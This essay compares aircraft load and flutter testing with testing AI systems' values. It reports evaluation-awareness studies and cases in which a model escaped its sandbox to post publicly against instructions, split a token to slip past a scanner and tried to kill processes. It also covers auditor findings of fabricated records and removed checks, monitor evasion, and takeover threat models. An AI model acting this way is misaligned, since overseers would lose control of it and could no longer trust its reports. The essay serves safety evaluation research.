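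The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon provided an example. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. The Next Web (September 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, gives the rates as 29.2 percent for Astra and 6.3 percent for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. This test and the earlier one both concern staying within an authorised scope, but they rank the two models in opposite orders. A result in one condition may not hold in another, which is why aircraft rules require proof in each critical loading condition.

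A test with zero failures also leaves the size of the safety margin unknown. If pulleys could lift a wing only to limit load, engineers would learn that the wing was at least that strong, but not whether it could carry the additional 50 percent. Testers of AI capabilities have already run into this problem. METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task can be, in the time it takes a skilled human, for a model to complete it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

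That limit concerns measuring ability, but a value test has the same problem if the agent behaves well even at the test's hardest level. With a safety factor of 1.5, a suite that was reliable only up to 16 hours could support approval only for jobs shorter than 11 hours, not for the month-long job, even if task length were a suitable load. A developer has to build harder situations before the old ones stop producing failures, just as METR has to find longer tasks.

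### A wing cannot tell a test from a flight

A wing bends the same way under 560,000 pounds of force whether pulleys or air supply it. A language model receives much more information about its situation, and many models use that information. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between testing and deployment in some layers of every model it examined. It also recounts that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

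Training meant to improve a model's capabilities can add to the problem. OpenAI researchers found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as this training went on. They call this "metagaming", and it increased in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models all did worse on a test of whether agents respect warnings than in comparable situations in real use, which were taken from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming agent. This is the opposite of the obvious fear, that models behave better when they think somebody is watching. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gaps as 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to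 83.7 percent of test runs and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to explain this result. When a model correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, the run succeeded 61.3 percent of the time. Only 22.8 percent of runs succeeded when the model thought it was being tested on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer.

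Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct or the incorrect purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions. The test situations only approximately matched the real ones, and the sample was small, with six models from one company.

This fits the anti-scheming result better than it first appears. A model that correctly suspects it is being tested for honesty can pass by being honest, but one that misreads the test can fail by doing what it thinks the test rewards. Awareness of being tested can therefore raise or lower the measured failure rate. Testers could correct for a rig that they knew always read 10 percent low, but here they may not know whether the measured rate is too high or too low.

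OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in production, so the scores could still help a buyer choose between two models. But someone setting an approved limit needs the actual failure rate, which the test got wrong by up to 37 points.

### The indistinguishability argument

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem. A "hypothesis" here is a complete account of how a model would behave after every possible sequence of inputs and actions. The theorem has three assumptions:

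1. Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of sequences.
2. The possible hypotheses include some in which behaviour depends on a signal correlated with being tested.
3. At least two hypotheses agree on all the behaviour that testers can observe and disagree elsewhere.

No test of behaviour alone can tell those two hypotheses apart, because any given test record has the same probability under both. A rule for choosing between them from the record can therefore do no better than guessing.

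The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which could be made about a wing too. Anyone can imagine a wing that matches every reading taken on the test rig but shatters at a load between two of them. Engineers dismiss that wing because physics rules it out. Santos-Grueiro accepts that such outside constraints would make a difference and presents the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The main question is whether anything known about training rules out a model that matches every test result but fails in conditions that weren't tested.

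Although the proof doesn't need the second assumption, a model's awareness of being tested makes the practical problem worse. Testers could otherwise leave less room for surprises by adding more situations, but an aware model may handle the same task differently in use because some small cue has changed.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a grid on which an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One imagined agent avoids lava in any layout. Another has learned to steer by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. A third treats plentiful guardrails as a sign of testing and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. All three can pass every test, so the tests can't be used to tell which agent is safe, or whether an unsafe one fails by mistake or by strategy.

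Santos-Grueiro also built a real example by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when a prompt openly signals an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal is only implied. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model on purpose, but not how often it happens by accident.

The most useful part for a tester is a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real jobs. Suppose the two are equally common, and let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and which of the two it is in (how much the first reveals about the second, in natural-log units). The chance of any given behaviour can then differ between tests and real jobs by at most √(2I). If the model's only cue correctly indicates which one it is in 60 percent of the time, I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points.

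A simpler version avoids the logarithms. If the best possible guesser given all the information the model has is right a fraction q of the time, the difference can't exceed 2q − 1. When q is 60 percent, the limit is again 20 points.

The limit is encouraging because it holds whatever the model's motives are, since a model that can't tell tests from use can't act on the difference. But it is very strict for rare failures. Realism alone can guarantee that misconduct is at most 0.1 percentage points more common in use than in tests only if q is no higher than 50.05 percent. Measuring q that precisely would take about four million cases, and a guesser less perceptive than the model would underestimate it.

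### Making tests resemble use

Developers have tried several ways to lower q. Telling the model that it is in real use works poorly. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told this in their system prompt still estimated a 15 to 55 percent probability that they were being evaluated. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised that estimate by 13 to 27 percent.

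Tests built from real work are better. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue from the same point. To test agents, it has another language model imitate the tools, using a snapshot of the files and the recorded tool responses. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models suspect a test about as often in these simulations as in production, unlike in traditional evaluations.

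The simulations also helped predict how often models would misbehave after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by at least half, they beat a forecast from earlier production data in 8 of 11 cases and a forecast from deliberately challenging prompts in all 4 cases. These samples are small, so chance could explain some of the advantage. If the simulations were only as good as the production-data forecast, they would still win at least 8 of 11 cases about one time in nine.

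*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses real tasks to study how models recognise tests. The researchers summarised tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code, a programming agent, and reran them in the test software. Comparing the reruns with the originals helps to separate cues in the software from cues in the task. The researchers also measured awareness by counting how often a model mentioned a test unprompted and by asking it to tell tests from real use. The second measure is closer to q, since a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

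Researchers can also try to suppress awareness by altering the model's internal activity. The altered model differs slightly from the one customers will use, and the change may affect its behavior in other ways. Testers would therefore want to make similar changes unrelated to awareness and check that they have little effect.

All of this makes tests more like ordinary use, but a margin requires tests harder than ordinary use. A month of real jobs may include none in which an agent would lose 15 hours by being honest. Testers have to invent such a job, and the more extreme it is, the more artificial it may look, as with PropensityBench's progress checks every second. OpenAI warns that newer models are better at spotting obstacles that seem designed as tests, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one model may seem artificial to the next.

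Testers can partly control for test awareness by starting from a real job, raising the load in small steps and measuring how often the agent suspects a test at each level. If the agent suspects a test in 10 percent of runs at every level, a rise in misconduct probably reflects the load. If suspicion climbs from 10 to 80 percent, the results at high load are hard to compare with those at low load.

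OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, which alter tasks and settings, watch how a model responds and adapt their next attempt. These auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search is good at finding failures but doesn't produce a failure rate for a given load, so OpenAI turns some of the findings into fixed tests that it can repeat on other models.

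### After a failed value test

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, OpenAI had to balance a model's persistence on difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions.

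This value test had consequences, and the response appears stricter than that of Airbus or Boeing, neither of which dropped its aircraft after missing the target by a few percent. But the aircraft makers knew the target in advance because the regulator had set it, and six FAA observers watched the 777X break. OpenAI set its own target and judged the result itself. Jain described the target without giving a number, so nobody outside the company could tell how far the model had missed it.

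OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. (The pause followed an incident with a different model, not GPT-6.1 Astra.)

The new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has mixed results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes an independent assessment by the company Gray Swan across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8 percent of cases, the lowest rate of any model tested. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8 percent.

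OpenAI's own tests gave less favorable results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes them from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). On most alignment tests the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger argues that a similar score from a more aware model is a regression. That may be too pessimistic, since Hsu and Arnesen found that awareness can also lower scores, but awareness does make the scores harder to compare. The evasion matters because monitors are among the few tools testers have besides pass/fail results.

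Leaving out obstacles is similar to the communication fault that helped lead OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An aircraft manufacturer in this position could show the strengthened part and calculate how much more load it would carry. The published results compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much of GPT-6.1 Astra's fault OpenAI fixed.

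## Extending the approved range in steps

Pulling on an airframe until it breaks shows how much force it can carry. A pull test can't reproduce flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the air flowing past. Test crews look for flutter in flight through envelope expansion, starting well below the speeds where they expect trouble and flying faster in steps.

AI developers do something similar when they release a system to a few users first. But they have no good equivalent of damping, which flight-test engineers measure to decide when to stop.

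### Why extra strength gives little protection

A wing bends and twists slightly after every bump. Normally the vibration dies away because the air and the structure take energy out of it. At higher speeds, the bending and twisting can combine so that the air adds energy instead. Past a critical speed, the air adds more energy than the structure can absorb, so each swing is larger than the last.

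Damping measures how quickly a vibration dies away. Engineers often give it as a percentage of the damping needed to bring a displaced wing back to rest without swinging. At 4 percent, each swing is about 22 percent smaller than the last. At zero the vibration continues unchanged, and below zero it grows. At −2 percent, each swing is about 13 percent larger than the last, so the vibration of a wing that swings five times a second grows tenfold in less than four seconds. Making that wing 50 percent stronger would let it survive about three more swings, or two-thirds of a second.

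Designers therefore prevent flutter by changing how a structure moves. The NASA survey *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case to a British bomber of 1916. Its fuselage twisted in time with its two elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail. The remedy was a tube that joined the elevators so that they had to move together.

14 CFR 25.629, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), requires airliners to be free of flutter up to 15 percent beyond design dive speed. Air pressure grows with the square of speed, so it is about 32 percent higher at that limit. In the 1940s the required speed margin was 20 percent.

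The invented airliner has a design dive speed of 400 knots, and nobody ever flies the last 70 knots of its required range, from 390 to 460. The FAA guidance document *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) describes a common way to cover those speeds by calculation. Engineers assume that the structure's own damping is 1.5 percent. They must then show that the air adds no energy to any important vibration below 400 knots, and that below 460 it never adds more than the structure can absorb.

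### How engineers choose the next speed

Early test crews flew to top speed and watched what happened. In 1935 a German engineer, von Schlippe, introduced a more careful method. He shook the aircraft with a rotating weight at one speed after another and plotted how far the structure moved, expecting the movement to grow rapidly near the flutter speed. German engineers used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed. According to Kehoe, this probably happened because the shaking equipment was too weak and the instruments were too poor.

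By the 1950s testers commonly worked in the following order, which is still the basis of the method:

1. The crew holds a steady speed.
2. The crew shakes the structure, for example with a sharp movement of the controls or with small vanes on the wingtips.
3. Sensors record how each vibration dies away, and engineers on the ground work out its frequency and damping.
4. The engineers compare the results with their calculations and with the readings at lower speeds.
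5. The test director either clears the aircraft for the next speed or stops the test.

The second step is easy to underestimate because an aircraft can fly smoothly beyond its flutter speed if nothing disturbs it enough. In one test in the 1950s, small rockets set off flutter 5 knots below a speed at which the pilot had already pulsed the rudder without incident. In 1986 a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, showed no flutter in tests that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence, but on a later flight in rough weather its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

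Suppose a smaller aircraft has a design dive speed of 370 knots, so it must be free of flutter up to about 425 knots. Its crew measures damping every 20 knots. The last column shows the speed at which a straight line through the latest two readings would reach zero damping.

| Speed (knots) | Damping (%) | Loss since last reading (points) | Projected flutter speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.0 | – | – |
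| 320 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 433 |
| 340 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 433 |
| 360 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 396 |

After three readings, the aircraft seems to meet the requirement with 8 knots to spare. The same line predicts damping of 2.2 percent at 360 knots, but the sensors show 1.8. The projected flutter speed drops to 396 knots, well below 425, and the test director stops the flights.

Damping is now falling faster, although nothing alarming has happened in flight and each swing still shrinks by about 11 percent. If the loss grew by the same amount again, to 1.4 points, damping would be 0.4 percent at 380 knots and would reach zero at about 385.

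The first projection was not very reliable. If each reading could be wrong by 0.2 points, the first three readings were compatible with flutter at any speed from 405 to 490 knots. Kehoe warns that engineers can't accurately extrapolate damping to higher speeds. They use the trend mainly to decide whether the next step is safe, which in this case meant projecting 20 knots ahead instead of 85.

The FAA sets no minimum damping for flight tests in its guidance. It asks manufacturers to look for a clear trend of damping against speed and, if they can't find one, to test at enough points to be confident that nothing is getting worse. NASA Tech Briefs' *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (2003) similarly recommends relying heavily on methods based on flight data for the last, fastest test points.

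### Flutter that gives little warning

Some aircraft go from stable to unstable within a few knots, so a crew that increases speed in steps of 20 knots could pass the critical speed between two good readings. Kehoe considers speeds near the speed of sound the most critical. Between 1947 and 1956 there were 21 cases of "buzz", a rapid vibration of control surfaces at those speeds. The FAA lists buzz among the effects that engineers can't yet analyse properly, and tells manufacturers to look for it in flight.

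Other kinds of flutter grow only to a limit. A panel of an aircraft's skin may ripple at a constant amplitude, which seems harmless until the metal fatigues. In the 1950s a fighter was lost because a hydraulic line attached to such a panel failed.

Whirl flutter involves the propellers. In March 1960 a Lockheed Electra airliner was cruising in clear weather when its right wing came off. Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New* reports that engineers then tested a one-eighth-scale model in a wind tunnel. In certain conditions the engine and propeller wobbled three times a second, the wing's natural flutter frequency. The FAA notes that failures of an engine mount, gearbox or shaft are especially important for this kind of flutter. Good readings from an undamaged aircraft may therefore be little evidence that a damaged one is safe, and manufacturers have to investigate such failures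 separately.

### The X-59

A current example is NASA's X-59, an experimental jet designed to fly faster than sound with a quiet thump instead of a loud boom. It first flew in October 2025. Mechanics then removed the engine, part of the tail and more than 70 panels for inspection. For the second flight, NASA (2026) planned to repeat a condition from the first, 230 mph at about 12,000 feet, before moving on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. If the jet behaved differently in the repeated condition, the maintenance work would be the likely cause.

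The crew didn't get that far. A few minutes into the flight the pilot saw a warning in the cockpit and, NASA reports, followed procedure and landed nine minutes after take-off. The later steps were larger:

| Date | Top speed | Altitude (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 230 mph | 12,000 |
| 10 and 14 April 2026 | Mach 0.95 | 43,000 |
| 5 June 2026 | Mach 1.1 | 43,400 |
| 12 June 2026 | Mach 1.4 | 55,000 |

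The figures for April come from Liberal.gr's *NASA* (2026), those for 5 June from NASA, and those for 12 June from Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). In late May, before the aircraft went supersonic, the team reviewed its progress using NASA's data from strain gauges throughout the aircraft.

The engineers had more than a record of safe landings to support the large step from Mach 1.1 to Mach 1.4 in a week. They compare flight data with a simulation that runs alongside each flight, and dpa-AFX's *NASA's Quiet Supersonic Plane Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* reports that the two matched closely, with no unexpected instability or excessive vibration. A larger step is easier to defend when every earlier reading has matched the prediction.

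NASA plans to fly the X-59 over towns at Mach 1.4. By October 2026 it had flown the aircraft at Mach 1.53, about 9 percent faster, so the tested range was already wider than the planned one. The team also went back to low, slow flight, where an aircraft has different problems. AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) put the total at more than 40 flights.

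### A proposal to test AI this way

In *The Right Stuff for AI* (December 2023), Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, suggested that AI developers borrow this method. Testers would begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they trust the design most, and move outwards to more demanding conditions. As with aircraft, the results would then set the limits for ordinary users.

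O'Connor acknowledges that an AI system's envelope has many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that it may keep changing if the system learns during use. The same input can also produce different outputs. He says nobody knows whether AI is hard to analyse by its nature, because the right instruments don't exist yet, or because the field is young. He takes some encouragement from medicine, which has learned a lot about the human body despite its complexity.

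The proposal is sensible, but it leaves out the measurement that makes envelope expansion work for flutter. O'Connor mentions accuracy and confidence, which describe how well a system performs, but a tester of values needs a measurement that gets worse before the system misbehaves. Without one, taking small steps only means that the first failure will probably happen close to the last success.

Staged release also often increases exposure more than it widens the tested range. Going from 100 users to 10,000 helps a developer find rare failures, but it barely widens that range if every user gives the agent one-hour jobs. To expand the envelope, the developer would have to lengthen the jobs, add permissions or increase whatever else counts as a load for that agent, preferably one at a time. Anthropic's former policy of testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute set a step size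 for testing capabilities rather than values.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a staged release that went wrong at an early stage. The company had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and first gave it to a limited number of staff, under monitoring. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-release tests had not revealed.

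In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, but OpenAI had told the model to post them only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

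In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

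OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions over long jobs. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and added a monitor that reviews the whole job and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

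Much of this is good flight-test practice. OpenAI began with a small group, stopped when something went wrong, and retested the conditions that had caused trouble before it continued. But a replay doesn't always lead the model to the same misconduct, and "considerably more" is hard to assess without numbers. The replay also tested the monitor together with the model, so it is weaker evidence about the model's own values.

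The "minor" label is questionable in one case. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. A flight-test engineer would want to investigate this as a near miss, because the outcome depended on luck.

The main difference from a flutter test is that OpenAI noticed the problem through the failures. Its account describes no earlier warning like the reading of 1.8 percent at 360 knots, which stopped the flights while the aircraft was still behaving well.

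### What could play the part of damping

An AI system's rate of misconduct is a poor counterpart to damping because it measures the failure itself. Engineers can measure damping on a wing that has never fluttered by disturbing it on purpose and seeing how fast the vibration dies out.

A tester could do something similar with an agent. The tester might disturb the agent by blocking a tool, or by writing a small policy breach into its notes as if the agent had committed it. The tester then counts how many breaches follow before the agent returns to permitted conduct. One breach can lead to another, as when an agent hides a mistake and later has to alter a log to keep it hidden.

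Let r be the average number of further departures that each departure directly causes. If r is below 1, a single disturbance leads to 1/(1 − r) departures in total, counting the first. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. At r = 1, the departures no longer die out on average, which corresponds to zero damping.

Suppose testers measure an r of 0.4 in one-hour jobs, 0.5 in two-hour jobs and 0.6 in four-hour jobs. Each doubling adds 0.1, so r should reach 1 in jobs of about 64 hours. They then try eight-hour jobs and find 0.8 where they expected 0.7. If each further doubling adds 0.2, r will reach 1 at 16 hours, so they should stop lengthening the jobs, even if every departure so far has been trivial.

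A test disturbance has to be strong enough to show whether the system recovers. If a developer only watches ordinary use, a month without problems may mean that the agent recovers well from temptation or that it met none. The Transavia's test crew were in the same position, because they met no rough air until later.

OpenAI's account does include a possible early warning. Its models became worse at remembering instructions as jobs grew longer, and training them to remember better also kept them aligned for longer. Testers can measure memory for instructions at every job length without waiting for misconduct, so they could plot it as flight testers plot damping. However, the model that split the login token remembered the scanner and worked around the restriction, so a memory test would have missed that failure.

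Any such measure would be less direct than damping, because zero damping is by definition the start of flutter, whereas r or memory would only be correlated with serious misconduct. An agent might settle down after every small disturbance in every test and still behave badly when it sees a new kind of opportunity. This would resemble flutter that begins within a few knots of airspeed, except that the agent might also have a reason to wait for the opportunity.

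### Steps that cannot be small or undone

Envelope expansion depends on testers being able to turn back. The X-59's pilot could land, and OpenAI could pause access, but OpenAI could not fully undo what its model had already done. The company quickly closed the model's submission on GitHub, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. That did no great harm, but a leaked password or a dangerous recipe would have been just as hard to take back.

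The more serious objection concerns AI systems that could take power from people. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could, for example, found and run a large company on its own. Developers can safely run some tests on such systems. But the systems have to behave well, "with no do-overs", the first time they spread around the world, invent new technologies and get a chance to entrench their power.

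Byrnes compares gradual testing to setting off progressively larger nuclear bombs to find out whether one of a certain size would ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth of that size, and then one two-tenths of it, wouldn't help, because each small test would pass and the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides AI development into two periods. "Before" is the period in which an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. "After" begins when it could do so if it preferred to. All safe testing happens Before, but the results have to hold After. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague called Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. The townspeople can still beat him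 up and deny him the job, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

The bomb comparison is convincing if each test gives only a pass or a fail, but weaker if testers can measure something that changes as disaster approaches. If physicists could measure, at each bomb size, the ratio of the heat the reaction supplied to the heat the surrounding air lost, they could plot it and stop long before it reached 1. Flutter testers use damping in the same way. The force of the objection therefore depends largely on whether testers can find a similar warning sign in an AI system's values.

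Aviation also has steps that can't be small. NASA called the first flight the X-59's biggest leap, because an aircraft is either on the ground or in the air. Engineers prepare for it with taxi tests, wind tunnels and calculations that experience with many earlier aircraft has confirmed. They also learned from crashes such as that of the Ju 90, which killed people but left others able to try again. Nobody has comparable experience of an AI crossing from Before to After.

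### Replies from gradual growth

One reply is that AI abilities grow gradually. If each new system is only a little more capable than the last, developers never have to take a large step, and they can correct problems as they appear.

Byrnes answers that however slowly AI improves, millions of very capable systems will eventually be at work in the world, and those conditions will differ greatly from any safe test environment. He is right that gradual growth doesn't remove this difference, but it may still help if a system with bad values acts too early.

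Suppose an AI that wants control would succeed in 1 percent of attempts in its first generation, 10 percent in the second and 90 percent in the third. Suppose also that it has a one-in-three chance of trying in each generation until it has tried once. If it tries in any of the three, its first attempt has about a 77 percent chance of failing, so developers would probably get a warning they could survive. If it instead waits for the third generation, its first attempt has only a 10 percent chance of failing. Gradual growth therefore protects people mainly against an AI that is impatient or misjudges its chances.

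The long-running model gives some support to the optimistic side, because it took obvious risks, told the user what it was doing and got caught. But it was trying to finish tasks, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was seeking power. Developers who train later models on such incidents may also remove the openness before the disposition to take such risks, which would make the next failure harder to see.

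Even a survivable warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with Newton's physics, which passed a huge number of tests before Einstein replaced it. One of the few signs of trouble was a tiny discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. They doubt that any regulator would have had the nerve, or the knowledge, to stop a vital project over it. In the damping example, a discrepancy of 0.4 percentage points was enough to stop the flights because the engineers had set the limit beforehand. AI developers could also agree on such limits in advance, but the limits would not catch a problem that produces no discrepancy.

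### Replies from weaker systems

Another reply is that developers can find failures in weaker systems and fix them before building stronger ones. Aircraft engineers do this with physical models. According to NASA Tech Briefs, NASA mounted a small test wing under an F-15 fighter to study flutter in flight, so the researchers didn't have to risk a full-sized wing.

According to the FAA's guidance, a wind-tunnel model can directly demonstrate an aircraft's flutter margin only if engineers have correctly scaled everything that affects flutter, including stiffness, weight distribution, shape and air pressure. A less exact model can still show trends, such as the effect of carrying more fuel.

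Weaker AI systems are probably useful in the second way. They may show that longer jobs make models worse at remembering instructions, or that a certain kind of training makes models hide their mistakes. To approve a stronger system based on these results, a developer would need to know which properties of the two systems have to match. Yudkowsky and Soares point to one that may be impossible to match. Testers could make a weak AI believe it has a chance to take over, but only because it is weak enough to be fooled. A stronger AI that has built the weapon or escape route itself, and understands it in detail, is in a different situation.

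The weaker tests can still be useful. If developers keep the kind of prediction record that a margin for values needs, several correct predictions in a row would be evidence that the method carries over from one system to the next, although all of them would come from Before.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that if 99.9 percent of a data centre's AI systems behave well, they could police the rest, much as reliable institutions are built from unreliable people. If three systems check each other and each fails independently once in 1,000 times, all three fail together once in a billion. But copies of one model don't fail independently. If only one failure in 100 comes from a flaw they all share, all three fail together at least once in 100,000 times, about ten thousand times as often. Using different models would help, as long as their developers didn't train them in much the same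 way. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a scheme in which AIs police each other has to work on the first real attempt.

Another commenter argues that making AI very reliable at narrow tasks would be a large part of the solution. Byrnes replies that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. He concedes that narrow reliability is better than nothing.

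A developer can often divide a step that seems too large. An agent meant to control a company's payments might first propose payments for a person to send. It might then send small payments after a day's delay, during which somebody can cancel them, and later move on to larger ones. At each stage the developer can disturb the agent, measure how it recovers and compare the result with a prediction.

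Some steps have no such halfway point. If an agent gains the ability to copy itself beyond the developer's reach, or to prevent its own retraining, pausing access no longer works. Testers can approach that ability in small steps and learn a lot on the way, but they can't test the ability itself and then undo the step. Byrnes thinks only a deep understanding of the system could justify such a step.

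## Justifying claims beyond the tested range

Engineers often approve aircraft for conditions that nobody has tested, relying on calculation instead. No pilot flew the last 70 knots of the invented airliner's flutter margin, and a static test covers only a few of the many combinations of load that a wing must withstand. Under US law (14 CFR 25.307), a manufacturer may use structural analysis in place of tests only for the kind of structure for which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". Otherwise it must test the structure at loads high enough to verify how it behaves.

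A developer who wants to use an AI system in situations harder than any it was tested in likewise needs a way of predicting its conduct that has already made correct predictions about similar systems.

### How the FAA judges an analysis

The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on this rule, describes one acceptable way to comply. The manufacturer first sorts each structure by how closely it resembles designs that have already been tested.

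| Class of structure | Resemblance to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different design or materials, or behaviour that existing analysis doesn't predict well | Analysis, with new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Similar or comparable design and materials | Analysis validated by earlier tests, with limited new tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | Analysis supported by earlier tests |

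A manufacturer that wants either of the easier classes has to justify it with a comparison that covers the loads, the internal stresses, how far parts bend, and how far the analysis extrapolates beyond the stresses reached in tests. Standard formulas are enough where engineers know exactly how force travels through the structure. For the complex structures of modern aircraft, the FAA trusts a computer model only after full-scale tests have validated it.

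Suppose the maker of the invented airliner raises its maximum weight by 4 percent, from 150,000 to 156,000 pounds. At ultimate load the wings must now hold 585,000 pounds, but the test wing carried only 562,500. The maker thickens the loaded parts by 4 percent and changes little else. The FAA gives a very similar case as an example of one that may need no new test. The load is outside the tested range, but the stress in the metal, which determines whether it breaks, is about the same as before. The analysis is convincing because it shows that the new case matches the tested one in the respect that matters.

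The FAA also wants an investigation whenever test and analysis disagree, even if the structure passed. A wing that bends much less than predicted may be strong enough, but the engineers have learned that their model is wrong, and they rely on that model for everything they didn't test.

When no reliable analysis exists, the manufacturer can rely on tests alone, but the tests have to cover all the critical loads. If a part is the only path for a flight load, the manufacturer also has to raise the test loads to correct for material strength, typically by a factor of 1.15 for metal. A manufacturer without a reliable analysis therefore has to test further than one that has it.

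### Software gets duties instead of a safety factor

Engineers can't add a 50 percent strength margin to code, and Parnas's argument about continuity rules out most reasoning from one input to the next. Aviation instead regulates how companies write and check software, mainly through DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's level, which determines how much work the developer must do.

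| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Much of the work is tracing. Engineers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and they must account for any code that no requirement explains. At level A, people other than the author must do many of the checks.

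The level A test requirement is easiest to see in an example. Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing should open if it is on the ground and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has pulled a lever. Three conditions make eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

- On the ground, wheels spinning, lever not pulled: the panels open.
- The same, but in the air: they stay shut.
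- On the ground, wheels still, lever not pulled: they stay shut.
- The same, but with the lever pulled: they open.

Each condition changes the result in at least one pair of tests, so each of them has a real effect on the decision.

All of this gives good grounds for believing that the program meets its requirements, but it doesn't give a probability of failure, and it doesn't help if the requirements are bad. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software that was largely working as designed repeatedly pushed their noses down.

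### Machine-learned components

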